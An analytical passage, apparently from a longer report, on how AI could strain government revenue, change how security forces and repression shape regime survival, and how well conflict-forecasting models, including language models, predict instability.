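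ITIF's model also weakens its own case by treating income that shifts from wages to profits as untaxed, although profits are taxed. If capital paid 15 per cent and labour 17, the labour share would have to fall by about 35 points before revenue dropped. With all three changes (2 per cent growth, labour taxed at 22 per cent, capital at 15), revenue would drop after a fall of about four and a half points, which is close to ITIF's original figure. Its errors largely cancel out, and ITIF is right that such a fall in one year would be extraordinary.

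More seriously, the model leaves out spending. Fiscal stress depends on revenue relative to obligations, and spending on pensions, health care and public salaries tends to grow with the economy. If revenue stayed flat for two years while obligations rose by 4 per cent a year, a government would face fiscal stress, even though ITIF's test would show no erosion of the tax base.

### A worked example

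A hypothetical economy produces 100 units, taxes labour income at 25 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, and starts with a labour share of 57 per cent. Its revenue is 0.25 × 57 + 0.15 × 43 = 20.7 units. If the labour share falls to 47 per cent and the state taxes the shifted income like other capital income, revenue falls to 19.7 units per 100 units of output. If the shifted income escapes tax altogether, because companies book it abroad or deduct it, revenue falls to 18.2 units.

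Output has to grow to make up the difference. Workers have also lost ten units of income at the original level of output, so the last column of the table adds two units, the cost of replacing a fifth of that loss.

| After the labour share falls to 47 per cent | Revenue per 100 units of output | Growth needed to keep revenue level | Growth needed to pay for support as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted income taxed at 15 per cent | 19.7 | 5% | 15% |
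| Shifted income untaxed | 18.2 | 14% | 25% |

An economy with real growth of 2 per cent a year takes about two and a half years to grow by 5 per cent, six and a half years to grow by 14 per cent, and more than a decade to grow by 25 per cent. The design of the tax system therefore matters at least as much as the size of the shock.

The last column is still optimistic because it holds all other spending fixed. If that spending grows in line with output, it stays at 20.7 units per 100 of output while revenue stays at 19.7, and growth cannot close the gap. Growth helps the budget only as long as the government lets pensions, salaries and services grow more slowly than the rest of the economy.

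A ten-point fall in the labour share is far larger than anything in the three illustrative cases. In the white-collar case, about 2 per cent of American jobs disappear. If those workers earned twice the average, their lost pay would equal a little over 2 per cent of national income, and the state would lose between 1 and 3 per cent of its revenue with output unchanged. Two years of ordinary growth would roughly make up that loss. In the recession case, output also falls, benefit claims rise, and governments lose revenue when many of them are trying to borrow at once.

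### What larger models find

Most of the more detailed studies of the United States project that AI will improve the budget, though by less than the growth alone would suggest. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, use tax rates close to those in the example: 15 per cent on the new capital income and an average of 25.9 per cent for the richest fifth of households. In their most disruptive scenario, all the extra income goes to capital and unemployment ends up two points higher. Federal debt after 30 years is lower than it would have been without AI by 49 per cent of GDP, compared with 94 per cent if workers in the richest fifth had shared the gains. The official projection has debt rising from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP, so in the most disruptive scenario debt would still be higher than it is today despite the extra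 growth, even before paying for any new support.

In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, debt falls by 39 points, 30 of them because spending grows more slowly than GDP and only two because revenue rises relative to GDP. They doubt that politicians would let spending lag like this, because most categories of spending have shown no downward trend relative to GDP for decades.

Iselin and Nunn's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash's *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) finds that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP. But displaced workers,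 lower taxes on capital, higher interest rates, longer lives and an arms race could together offset more than half of that gain.

The revenue outlook is worse for countries that buy their AI from abroad. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated an average OECD member under six scenarios. Over ten years, total revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15 per cent lower, and was up to 28 per cent lower after subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers. Much of the difference from the American studies comes from who can tax the profits. If a French insurer replaces clerks with software from California, the French state loses the tax on their wages and may have no right to tax the supplier's profit.

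These simulations depend heavily on growth, which nobody can forecast. It is still telling that even the favourable American ones leave a large deficit.

### Tax receipts in 2026

The AI boom has so far brought some governments a lot of tax revenue. South Korea makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need, and Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) reports an official forecast of 478.6 trillion won (about $353 billion) in tax revenue for the year, 28 per cent more than in 2025. Corporate tax accounts for about half of the increase. The finance ministry expects corporate tax to raise more than personal income tax in 2027 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Korea's experience shows that taxes on profits can support a state well when the profitable companies are domestic.

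Gains on residents' shares have raised California's tax revenue, which the state expects to be $53 billion higher over three budget years than it had assumed in 2025, according to Marsden (2026) in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*. The state still faces a deficit. Its nonpartisan Legislative Analyst forecasts a gap of $15 billion a year by 2028–29 if the stock market merely slows, and $35 billion a year if it crashes in 2027, according to Yu (2026) in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*. The State of California's *May Revision* (2026) puts capital gains in 2025 at 8 per cent of personal income. The only other times they were that high in the past 30 years were the dot-com boom, the housing bubble and the pandemic surge, and markets fell by at least 20 per cent after each.

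Such windfalls can cause fiscal stress later, because governments commit to permanent spending while the money is coming in and voters resist cuts when it stops. For that reason, some Koreans want a fund to save part of the chip revenue for bad years.

Federal receipts in the United States don't yet show a shrinking labour tax base. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that income and payroll taxes each brought in 5 per cent more between October 2025 and April 2026 than a year earlier, while corporate tax brought in 23 per cent less. By June the fall in corporate tax receipts was 24 per cent, or $86 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

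Corporate tax revenue fell even though American companies were earning much more before tax in 2026 than in 2025. This is probably because the 2025 tax law lets companies deduct many investments immediately, and AI companies were investing enormous sums. Some of the missing revenue is only delayed, because a company that deducts a data centre this year cannot deduct it again. Even so, the fall in revenue makes the lower row of the table, where the shifted income escapes tax, look more realistic for the first few years than the statutory rate of 21 per cent would suggest.

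Rainey reports that total federal revenue in October 2026 was $36 billion lower than a year earlier. Monthly revenue can swing for many reasons, so this drop does not show an AI effect.

### Which states have most to lose

States that rely on payroll taxes are the most directly exposed to falling employment. In 2024 social security contributions were the largest source of revenue in ten of the 46 countries that the OECD's *Restoring Public Finances* compares, including Germany. When a worker in such a state loses a job, the state loses revenue and has to pay the worker benefits. But these are mostly rich countries with good credit, so they would have years to change their taxes. They have been slow to start, and according to the OECD, recent revenue measures have favoured short-term steps such as higher tobacco duties over preparation for structural change.

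Taxes on goods and services were the main source of revenue in another sixteen countries, and poorer countries also tend to depend on them. Revenue from these taxes holds up better at first, because people who lose their jobs keep spending their savings and benefits, but it falls when those run out. The Philippines would lose both income tax and VAT if software replaced call-centre workers, and could recover some of the money only by taxing the imported software. Raising VAT to fill the gap would repeat what Kenya tried, in a country where many people have not shared in the gains.

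Oil and mineral exporters hardly tax wages, so AI would affect their revenue through commodity prices. It could raise or lower those prices, since data centres need gas and copper but a financial crash would reduce demand for both. Iraq gets about nine tenths of its government revenue from oil and spends a large part of it on public salaries. When the oil price collapsed in 2020, the government paid millions of employees and pensioners late. The state survived, partly because the price recovered within a year. Governments that rely on resource revenue also depend less on taxpayers' goodwill, so they can more easily ignore their citizens in good years.

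Aid-dependent states have the least control over their income. Before August 2021, grants paid for about three quarters of Afghanistan's public spending, and many of its soldiers and police had gone unpaid for months when the Taliban reached Kabul. Corruption had taken some of the money, and the withdrawal of American troops and air support mattered more than the budget. Still, Afghanistan is the clearest recent case of a state whose forces stopped fighting while its revenue depended on foreign donors. AI could reduce such a state's revenue without displacing any of its workers, because a donor government with falling tax revenue and unemployed voters of its own would find foreign aid one of the easiest things to cut.

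Poor countries that borrow abroad could suffer even if AI succeeds. Dynan and colleagues note that faster productivity growth generally raises interest rates, and investment in data centres already competes for the world's savings. A rise of one percentage point would be manageable for a government that can tax a booming economy. But Kenya spends about a third of its revenue on interest and may gain little growth from AI, so it would again face the kind of choices that led crowds to enter parliament in 2024. *How governments might respond to the economic upheaval* argues that governments usually have years to rebalance their taxes, even if jobs disappear within months, but that unprepared governments may face hyperinflation or default. Governments need credit to get through those years, and those with the least credit are mostly in countries where the task force's model already puts the risk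 of instability highest.

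## Security forces, repression and rulers who need fewer workers

A bankrupt or hated government can stay in office as long as its soldiers and police obey it. Kenya's police fired on the crowds that broke into parliament in 2024, and the president kept his job. In Nepal a year later, police abandoned their posts and the prime minister resigned. Job losses and unpaid wages caused by AI might give workers and soldiers more reason to turn on a ruler, but AI surveillance and automation might also let the ruler manage with fewer of both.

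### Why soldiers refuse

A soldier who refuses an order alone risks prison or death, but if his whole regiment refuses, nobody is left to punish him. His choice depends on what he expects his comrades to do, so an army can look loyal for weeks and then change sides in a day.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan estimate that a nonviolent campaign was 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This figure only makes sense as a multiplier of the odds, which would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to about 92 per cent. It probably overstates the effect of defections, because soldiers often switch sides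 when they can see that the ruler is losing.

A state is most at risk of collapse when its security forces split. In Tunisia in 2011, the army stood aside, the president fled, and the ministries kept working. In Bahrain the same year, forces recruited largely from the Sunni minority cleared a mostly Shia protest camp, and the monarchy survived. In Syria, tens of thousands of soldiers deserted while the core units stayed loyal, leading to a long civil war. In 2023, Sudan's army went to war against a paramilitary force that a former dictator had built up partly to protect himself from coups.

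### Madagascar, October 2025

Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar's capital, Antananarivo, on 25 September 2025. Paingotra (2026) recalls in *Un an de Refondation* that brutal policing, notably by the gendarmerie, halted the movement.

On Saturday 11 October a unit called CAPSAT left its barracks and joined the crowd. It is often described as elite, although AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) calls it a contingent of administrative and technical officers. Its leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, told other soldiers, "do not accept orders from your superiors to shoot at your friends". According to Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025), he also asked units that would not join him to close their gates and wait for instructions. This made it easier to refuse orders, because a soldier could disobey by staying indoors and could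 expect others to do the same.

CAPSAT's men escorted the protesters to the capital's symbolic May 13 square. On Sunday the unit claimed control of all the armed forces and installed its own army chief, and President Andry Rajoelina left the country on a French military aircraft. By Tuesday parliament had voted to impeach him and Randrianirina had announced on national radio, "We have taken the power" (Taha, 2025, *Madagascar protests*). The police had contained the protesters for more than two weeks, but the protesters won within days of the soldiers changing sides.

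The same unit had helped Rajoelina take power in 2009. That history was arguably a better warning sign than the water supply, which had been bad for years, but one case isn't enough to establish this.

The state did not collapse. The constitutional court approved the takeover, and Randrianirina was sworn in as president on 17 October. He promised elections within two years, but according to Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar : Randrianirina refuse le dialogue* (2026), no binding text sets that deadline, and a year after taking office he ruled out political dialogue. Young people had marched for electricity and accountable government, but their protests ended with a colonel in power. AI played no obvious part in this, but a ruler who studied the case would see the value of a security force that could not change sides.

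### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI can help a government control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

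Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest led local security agencies to buy more of this technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest. To check whether some other local change had caused both, they used only the unrest they could predict from the weather combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect nearly doubled.

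It is harder to test whether the systems worked, because police buy them where they expect unrest. The researchers therefore looked at how unrest in each prefecture changed with weather that usually encourages people to protest. An extra standard deviation of past facial-recognition purchases weakened the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. With high-resolution cameras as well, the reduction was half or more. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better-run local governments.

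The basic estimate of a quarter is statistically weak, though less so with more controls. It also concerns fairly minor unrest. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI. A system that deters a few hundred people from gathering outside a town hall may do little against a million people in a capital, because the police can't arrest them all.

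They also found that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people and assigning a larger share of recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This bears directly on loyalty because the state needed fewer officers to face a crowd.

Governments without an AI industry can buy surveillance AI from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import it from China after domestic unrest. Their institutions tended to deteriorate over the same period, although the imports may not have been the cause.

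### A model of automation and repression

If automation makes workers poorer and angrier, a government that represents the owners of capital can respond by slowing automation, sharing the proceeds or repressing the workers. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models that choice mathematically.

In the model, machines or workers can do any task, and a revolt succeeds if enough workers join it. A worker who joins gives up a wage. If the revolt wins, the rebels take the owners' capital. Before the government does anything, the chance that the regime survives is

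(1/β) × (labour share / capital share),

where β measures how rewarding a successful revolt is. Automation raises the danger in two ways, since lower wages leave workers with less to lose and higher profits leave them with more to seize. Suppose a regime has a 90 per cent chance of survival with a labour share of 57 per cent. If the share falls to 47 per cent, the formula puts its chance at 60 per cent. Nobody has fitted the model to real countries, so the direction matters here and the size does not.

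The most surprising response is to slow automation. The owners' expected income is their profits multiplied by the chance of keeping them. Higher profits make revolt more tempting and lower that chance in exact proportion, so expected income equals total wages divided by β. Owners acting together would therefore choose the level of automation that maximises wages. Individual firms automate more than that because each ignores its small contribution to the risk of revolt. Rulers have occasionally held back labour-saving technology. The Roman emperor Vespasian is said to have rewarded an engineer for a labour-saving way to move columns but declined to use it because the poor needed the work.

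The government can also tax income and spend the money on public services that rebels would lose. This allows more automation, but the government has to share more as automation increases. In a fully automated economy, the owners do best when the tax takes half of all output.

Owners do better with repression than redistribution in the long run because repression costs a fixed share of output however much the economy automates. If it costs 20 per cent of output and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a successful revolt, the owners of a fully automated economy can expect to keep 76 per cent (0.8 × 0.95). With redistribution they can expect to keep less than half. A government that uses repression also no longer needs to limit automation to keep workers from revolting, so it automates further. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that automation and repression reinforce each other unless repression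 is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. A society may redistribute at first and switch to repression once it has accumulated enough capital. Letting firms in the model invent new tasks for workers does not change the result.

They extend the argument to democracy, where workers are the majority and vote for the highest tax they can enforce. If the costs of repression were the same, the owners of a fully automated economy would gain from a coup whenever that tax exceeded 24 per cent. Taxes in rich democracies already average about a third of GDP.

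That last result calls for caution because, in the model, owners can always organise a coup, it always succeeds, and the soldiers always obey afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that repression needs forces "trained and willing" to suppress protest, but that willingness failed in Madagascar. Real governments also combine force and redistribution, which the model rules out as pointless. Brazil answered land protests in the 1990s with some of each. In 2011 Saudi Arabia banned demonstrations and announced about $130 billion of new spending on its citizens. The model explains well why owners might come to prefer force, but it gives little indication of whether they could use it.

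### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a related danger in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. Governments and companies pay for schools and tolerate independent-minded citizens partly because they need productive people. If AI did most of the work, they would get their money from AI and have less reason to invest in people. The name refers to the "resource curse", the idea that oil wealth harms a country because its rulers don't need a thriving, taxpaying population.

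*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with oil states and extends it to the security forces. A government can't treat its soldiers and police, or the groups they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand by while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints, and a government that could predict protests could stop them before they grew.

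Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might look well run, with less crime, less petty corruption and more tax revenue, while its citizens lost any way to change it. This is close to the opposite of state collapse. It is also a long way off, because it requires AI to do most of a country's work and much of its policing. In 2026 the American government still got most of its revenue from taxes on labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

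### What oil did to regimes and civil wars

Oil states offer a partial test of the idea, because their governments have relied for decades on revenue that few of their citizens help to produce. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980 oil states have been 50 per cent more likely than others to be autocracies and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

The claim about autocracy has been seriously challenged. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so we can learn little about oil's effect by comparing it with Denmark. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead compared countries with their own pasts, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made countries less democratic, and some of their estimates suggested the opposite.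 Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only around the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took the profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who collects the revenue rather than on how much there is.

The evidence better supports the idea that oil keeps existing rulers in place. Benjamin Smith, who found that low prices in the 1980s bust did not bring regimes down, also found that oil wealth in general went with longer-lasting regimes. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015), in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, traced this to a lower risk of being replaced by a rival dictatorship, with no clear effect on the chance of democracy. Oil-rich rulers still need soldiers, but oil income also raised military spending, which may have bought off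 the officers most able to stage a coup.

Studies conflict on whether oil makes civil war more likely. Smith found fewer civil wars in oil-rich states, while Ross found more. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui's *Oil and Conflict* (2013) found no robust link after controlling for lasting differences between countries. Yu-Hsiang Lei and Guy Michaels studied discoveries of giant oilfields, whose timing is partly luck, and estimated in 2014 that a discovery raised the likelihood of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points. The increase was largest in countries with recent conflict or coups. Oil seems to help rulers who have firm control and endanger those who don't, which would explain some of the disagreement.

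Norway and Britain were established democracies when they found oil, and both remained democracies. This is fairly strong evidence against a quick intelligence curse in rich democracies, although voters in both countries kept working and paying taxes, and the theory is about what happens when voters stop doing so.

### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Concentrated revenue is worth fighting over. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, higher profits make revolt more attractive, and Libyan militias fought for years over oil terminals after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi. A data centre would be harder for rebels to exploit, because it needs chips, engineers, a great deal of electricity and paying customers, and might soon stop running if they captured it. But they could still get revenue from it by capturing the government that taxes it. Generals and ministers are better placed to do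 that than rural guerrillas, so a fight over this revenue would more likely be a coup than a civil war.

Most governments would not have this revenue, because the profits from AI go mainly to companies in the United States and China. A country that imports its AI would be more like an oil importer when prices rise. For the weak states where collapse is most likely, running out of money to pay soldiers is therefore a more pressing worry than the intelligence curse.

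Such a ruler might still get help from abroad. Since the takeover in Madagascar, Russia has sent trainers to the country's military and donated helicopters, tanks, drones and rifles, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar Marks Uprising Anniversary as Russian Influence Grows* (2026). A foreign government could supply surveillance software on similar terms. The ruler would then depend less on local officers and more on a supplier who could stop updating the software.

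Human officers also still carry out the orders. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but an officer has to arrest her. Until machines can make arrests and hold streets, AI reduces the number of people a ruler must keep loyal but doesn't eliminate the need for them. Those who remain become more powerful. A technician who can switch off the cameras during an uprising may matter as much as a colonel who commands troops. Regime insiders have removed far more autocrats than crowds have, and they would be the ones operating the system. AI could also search officers' messages for signs of a plot, but whoever read the results would be well placed to plot against the ruler.

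### Less collapse, more dictatorship

Surveillance and automated policing could make a state less likely to collapse. Police who identify organisers early can stop a protest before anyone has to order soldiers to shoot, and an army that never gets such an order is less likely to split. The same tools help an elected leader stay in office illegally. So AI could plausibly lower the risk of collapse while raising the risk of authoritarian rule, at least in states that can afford the technology and keep the few people who run it loyal.

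The task force's count of adverse regime changes would hide such a shift because it combines collapses with moves toward dictatorship. About 45 of its 136 cases were collapses. If AI halved those and raised the other 91 by a quarter, there would be about 23 collapses and 114 moves toward dictatorship. The total would be 137, almost the same as before.

Autocracies that only tightened their control would not appear in the count, and the forecasting model would assign them a lower risk. In that model, the odds of an onset are about six times as high in a partial autocracy as in a full one. If a partial autocracy with a yearly risk of 2 per cent became a full one by using AI to crush its remaining opposition, its predicted risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

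## How much early warning the models could give

The task force built its model to warn of instability two years ahead. How useful that warning would be in an AI shock depends on how often the model has been right and whether the conditions that made it right still hold.

### The task force's test

Goldstone and colleagues tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004. They set its weights using only earlier data, ranked every stable country in each year by estimated risk, and treated the riskiest fifth as predicted to have an onset of instability two years later.

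| Ranking | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth | 18 | 233 |
| Remaining four fifths | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86 per cent. Only 18 of its 251 alarms, about 7 per cent, were followed by an onset. The base rate in these years was 1.7 per cent, so a flagged country was about four times as likely to become unstable as the average country. Fourteen of the onsets were in the riskiest tenth, where about 11 per cent of alarms were followed by an onset.

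In an average year the list had 25 countries, and fewer than two of them later had an onset. A foreign ministry could sensibly use the list to decide where to post analysts, update evacuation plans or pay for election monitors. It could not use the list to justify sending troops or cutting off loans, because it would be wrong about 13 countries for every one it was right about. If preparation always prevented the crisis, acting on every alarm would be worth the money as long as a crisis cost at least 14 times as much as preparing for it. If preparation worked one time in five, the crisis would have to cost 70 times as much. Even then, civil wars are expensive enough to justify a lot of cheap preparation.

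Governments often don't prepare for risks that still look abstract. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning without response*, existing emergencies leave them with little willingness or capacity to do so, and it is unclear what should trigger a response. Governments can also defend inaction more easily when a list of at-risk countries is usually wrong about any given country on it.

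The test also somewhat overstated the model's accuracy. The weights came from earlier years, but the researchers had chosen the four predictors using data up to 2003, which included most of the onsets in the test. Only four onsets fell outside that data, and the model placed three of them in the riskiest fifth. That is encouraging, but four cases are too few to be strong evidence.

### What happened after 2004

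*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) ran the model on later years. Between 2005 and 2014, the fifth of countries it rated riskiest contained only 35.3 per cent of the onsets. Flagging a fifth of countries at random would have caught 20 per cent. If the base rate stayed the same, precision fell to about 3 per cent, or some 32 false alarms for each correct warning.

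The Arab uprisings of 2011 did not explain the decline in the model's accuracy, even though they struck autocracies that the model rated as fairly safe. Its accuracy had varied a great deal across the whole period that Bowlsby and colleagues studied, and it happened to peak in the decade that the task force used for its test.

They found similar problems in two other models. One, by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, forecasts nonviolent uprisings, and the other, by Håvard Hegre and others, forecasts whether armed conflicts will start or continue. Chenoweth was therefore criticising her own work, and Ulfelder had been the task force's research director, so the criticism did not come from outsiders promoting a rival model.

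Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time, and they warn against treating a successful forecast as proof of the theory behind it. Neither the model's accurate forecasts in one decade nor its poor ones in another proved whether factionalism causes instability.

Part of the decline may come from how researchers chose the variables. If they try hundreds and keep the few that fit best, some will have fitted by chance and will predict poorly on new data. There are also only about two onsets a year, so a decade's score depends on roughly 20 cases, although chance alone is unlikely to lower a model's score from 86 per cent to 35. Whichever explanation is right, odds ratios estimated on data up to 2003 are an unreliable guide to the late 2020s.

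*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), a paper on a newer forecasting model, still lists the changing nature of conflict as a reason to doubt that anyone can predict conflict systematically.

### Continuing violence and new violence

Newer systems update monthly or weekly, and most forecast deaths or violent events instead of regime crises. Their scores can look far better than the task force's, largely because these outcomes are easier to predict. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries, or 40 per cent of the total, had at least one conflict death between August 2024 and July 2025. A forecast that the same places would be violent again the next year would usually be right.

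The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, or VIEWS, forecasts conflict deaths by country and by small squares of territory. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) compared it with a model that used only past patterns of violence. Over 36 months, the simple model had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen violent case above a randomly chosen peaceful one 93 per cent of the time. Its average precision, taken across all possible alarm thresholds, was only 0.27. The AUROC is high because nearly all the peaceful cases are easy to recognise, but the model still raises many false alarms among the difficult ones, which lowers its precision. The best version of VIEWS did only slightly better on average, and did worse in the first three months.

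Relying on past violence can lead a forecast to predict violence in too many places, as happened on the border between Kenya and Somalia. The VIEWS forecast for the first half of 2023 closely resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The example may not be typical, because the researchers chose it to promote a rival model, which predicted eight such squares.

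VIEWS has also run an unusually fair forecasting competition, with entries submitted before anyone could know the results. In June 2024, 13 research teams submitted forecasts from 23 models for the following twelve months, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2024). By February 2025, PRIO reported, the organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, led both the national and the local rankings. Conflictology roughly assumes that each place will go on as it has recently. It is hard to beat on average because most places do, but it could never warn of a first outbreak of conflict in a peaceful country.

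More elaborate forecasts also tend to follow events. As the war in Sudan got worse in late 2025, the VIEWS projection of deaths there in 2026 more than doubled within a month, according to PRIO (2025). PRIO says the system's forecasts tend to be conservative.

### How hard a first outbreak is to predict

Conflictforecast, a system that economists developed, separates the two problems most clearly. It sorts more than six million news items since 1989 into 15 topics and combines each country's mix of topics with its history of violence. In *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) report how well it forecast armed conflict up to twelve months ahead. They set the threshold for armed conflict at 0.5 deaths per million people a month, which is 25 deaths in a country of 50 million.

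The system could predict just over half of all outbreaks, with more than 80 per cent of its alarms correct. Many of those outbreaks came soon after an earlier round of fighting. In countries that had been at peace for more than five years, it predicted about 20 per cent of outbreaks, and about 20 per cent of its alarms were correct. If ten such countries were about to have an outbreak, the system would raise roughly ten alarms, of which two would be correct, and it would miss the other eight outbreaks.

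These forecasts are still informative, since only a few per cent of such countries have an outbreak in any given year. Their accuracy has also declined less than that of the task force's model. Mueller and colleagues found little decline between 2010 and 2023, a period that included the Arab uprisings and the pandemic. They retrain the system every month, which probably helps, and past violence seems to remain a useful predictor even as the reasons for fighting change.

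A version that uses only the news correctly identified 82 per cent of escalations three months ahead, against 71 per cent for the full system. But it correctly identified only 52 per cent of the periods without an escalation, against 87 per cent for the full system, so it gives many more false alarms. Mueller and colleagues recommend it to people who want to spot very unusual events. They also note that changes in commodity prices did little to improve forecasts of new conflicts.

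The third well-known system belongs to ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protests around the world. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the system forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and province for each of the next six four-week periods. Its inputs include recent violence, protests, peace agreements, infant mortality and political institutions. The Paris Peace Forum's *CAST* (2023) stresses that the system covers the occurrence and escalation of violence as well as its onset.

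ACLED (2025) reported that the forecasts for May 2025 were within 5 per cent of the actual number of violent events in five countries that had at least 20 such events. Those five are probably a small share of the countries with at least that many. The forecasts were far too low for Ukraine, Palestine and India, which exchanged strikes with Pakistan that month. In April the system had also underestimated violence in Yemen and overestimated it in Sudan and Syria, according to another monthly report by ACLED (2025). An error of several hundred events in a country already at war matters to an aid agency planning deliveries, but it has little bearing on whether a peaceful state is about to break down.

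Another public tool forecasts conflicts with at least ten deaths in the next twelve months, including conflicts already under way. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024) reports that half of the tool's conflict predictions are false positives.

### When the answers leak into the test

Some of machine learning's apparent success at predicting civil war came from errors. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan re-examined four studies in which complex models had seemed to predict civil war much better than logistic regression, an older and simpler method. All four had data leakage, meaning that information about the test cases had got into the training data. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

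Even a routine step like filling gaps in a dataset can cause leakage. If researchers estimate missing values for the training and test cases together, the outcomes they are trying to predict can influence the model's inputs. VIEWS avoided this in its competition by collecting forecasts before the events.

Leakage is even harder to prevent with language models, because they train on huge amounts of text that may describe the outcome. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) raises this problem for geopolitical forecasting and cites research showing that models told to act as if they don't know what happened don't reliably do so. The cleanest test is to have the models forecast future events and wait for the outcomes, but fewer than one state collapses a year worldwide, so collecting even 20 cases would take more than two decades.

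### Forecasts by language models

Conflicts that get worse are common enough to test sooner. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in the next 30 days. She measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* (the share of real escalations caught):

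F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Violence escalated in 132 of the 660 test cases. Always predicting escalation would give a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, for an F1 score of 0.333. GPT-4o also scored 0.333, Llama scored 0.374, and a logistic regression using eleven facts about recent violence scored 0.402.

The models' predictions seem to have depended more on the country than on what was happening there at the time. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that English-language media rarely cover, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations that occurred. Giving the models recent counts of violent events made their overall scores worse.

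Nemkova tested models from 2024 and, in the main comparison, gave them only a country's name and the dates. Newer models that can search the news might do much better, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

A weaker forecaster can also improve a stronger one's forecasts when the two are combined. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) compared four openly available language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. Most of the existing forecasts came from prediction markets and groups of human forecasters, and some came from statistical models. The paper used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. Lower scores are better, and a 70 per cent forecast of something that does happen scores 0.09. The best language model's score was 25 per cent worse than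 that of the existing forecasts, but combining language model forecasts with the existing ones improved the existing score by about 3 per cent.

The combination works because the two sources make different mistakes. If a market tends to be overconfident when a language model disagrees with it, moving the market's figure partway towards the model's will help, even if the model is less accurate on its own. The corrections were larger where few people had traded or made forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues found that the models were only about half as useful if they were given the existing forecast first.

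That could be useful for small, poor countries, since few people bet on events such as a coup in Guinea-Bissau. But a gain of 3 per cent across thousands of mixed questions is modest, and it may not apply to events as rare as state collapse.

### Forecasts for a decade or more

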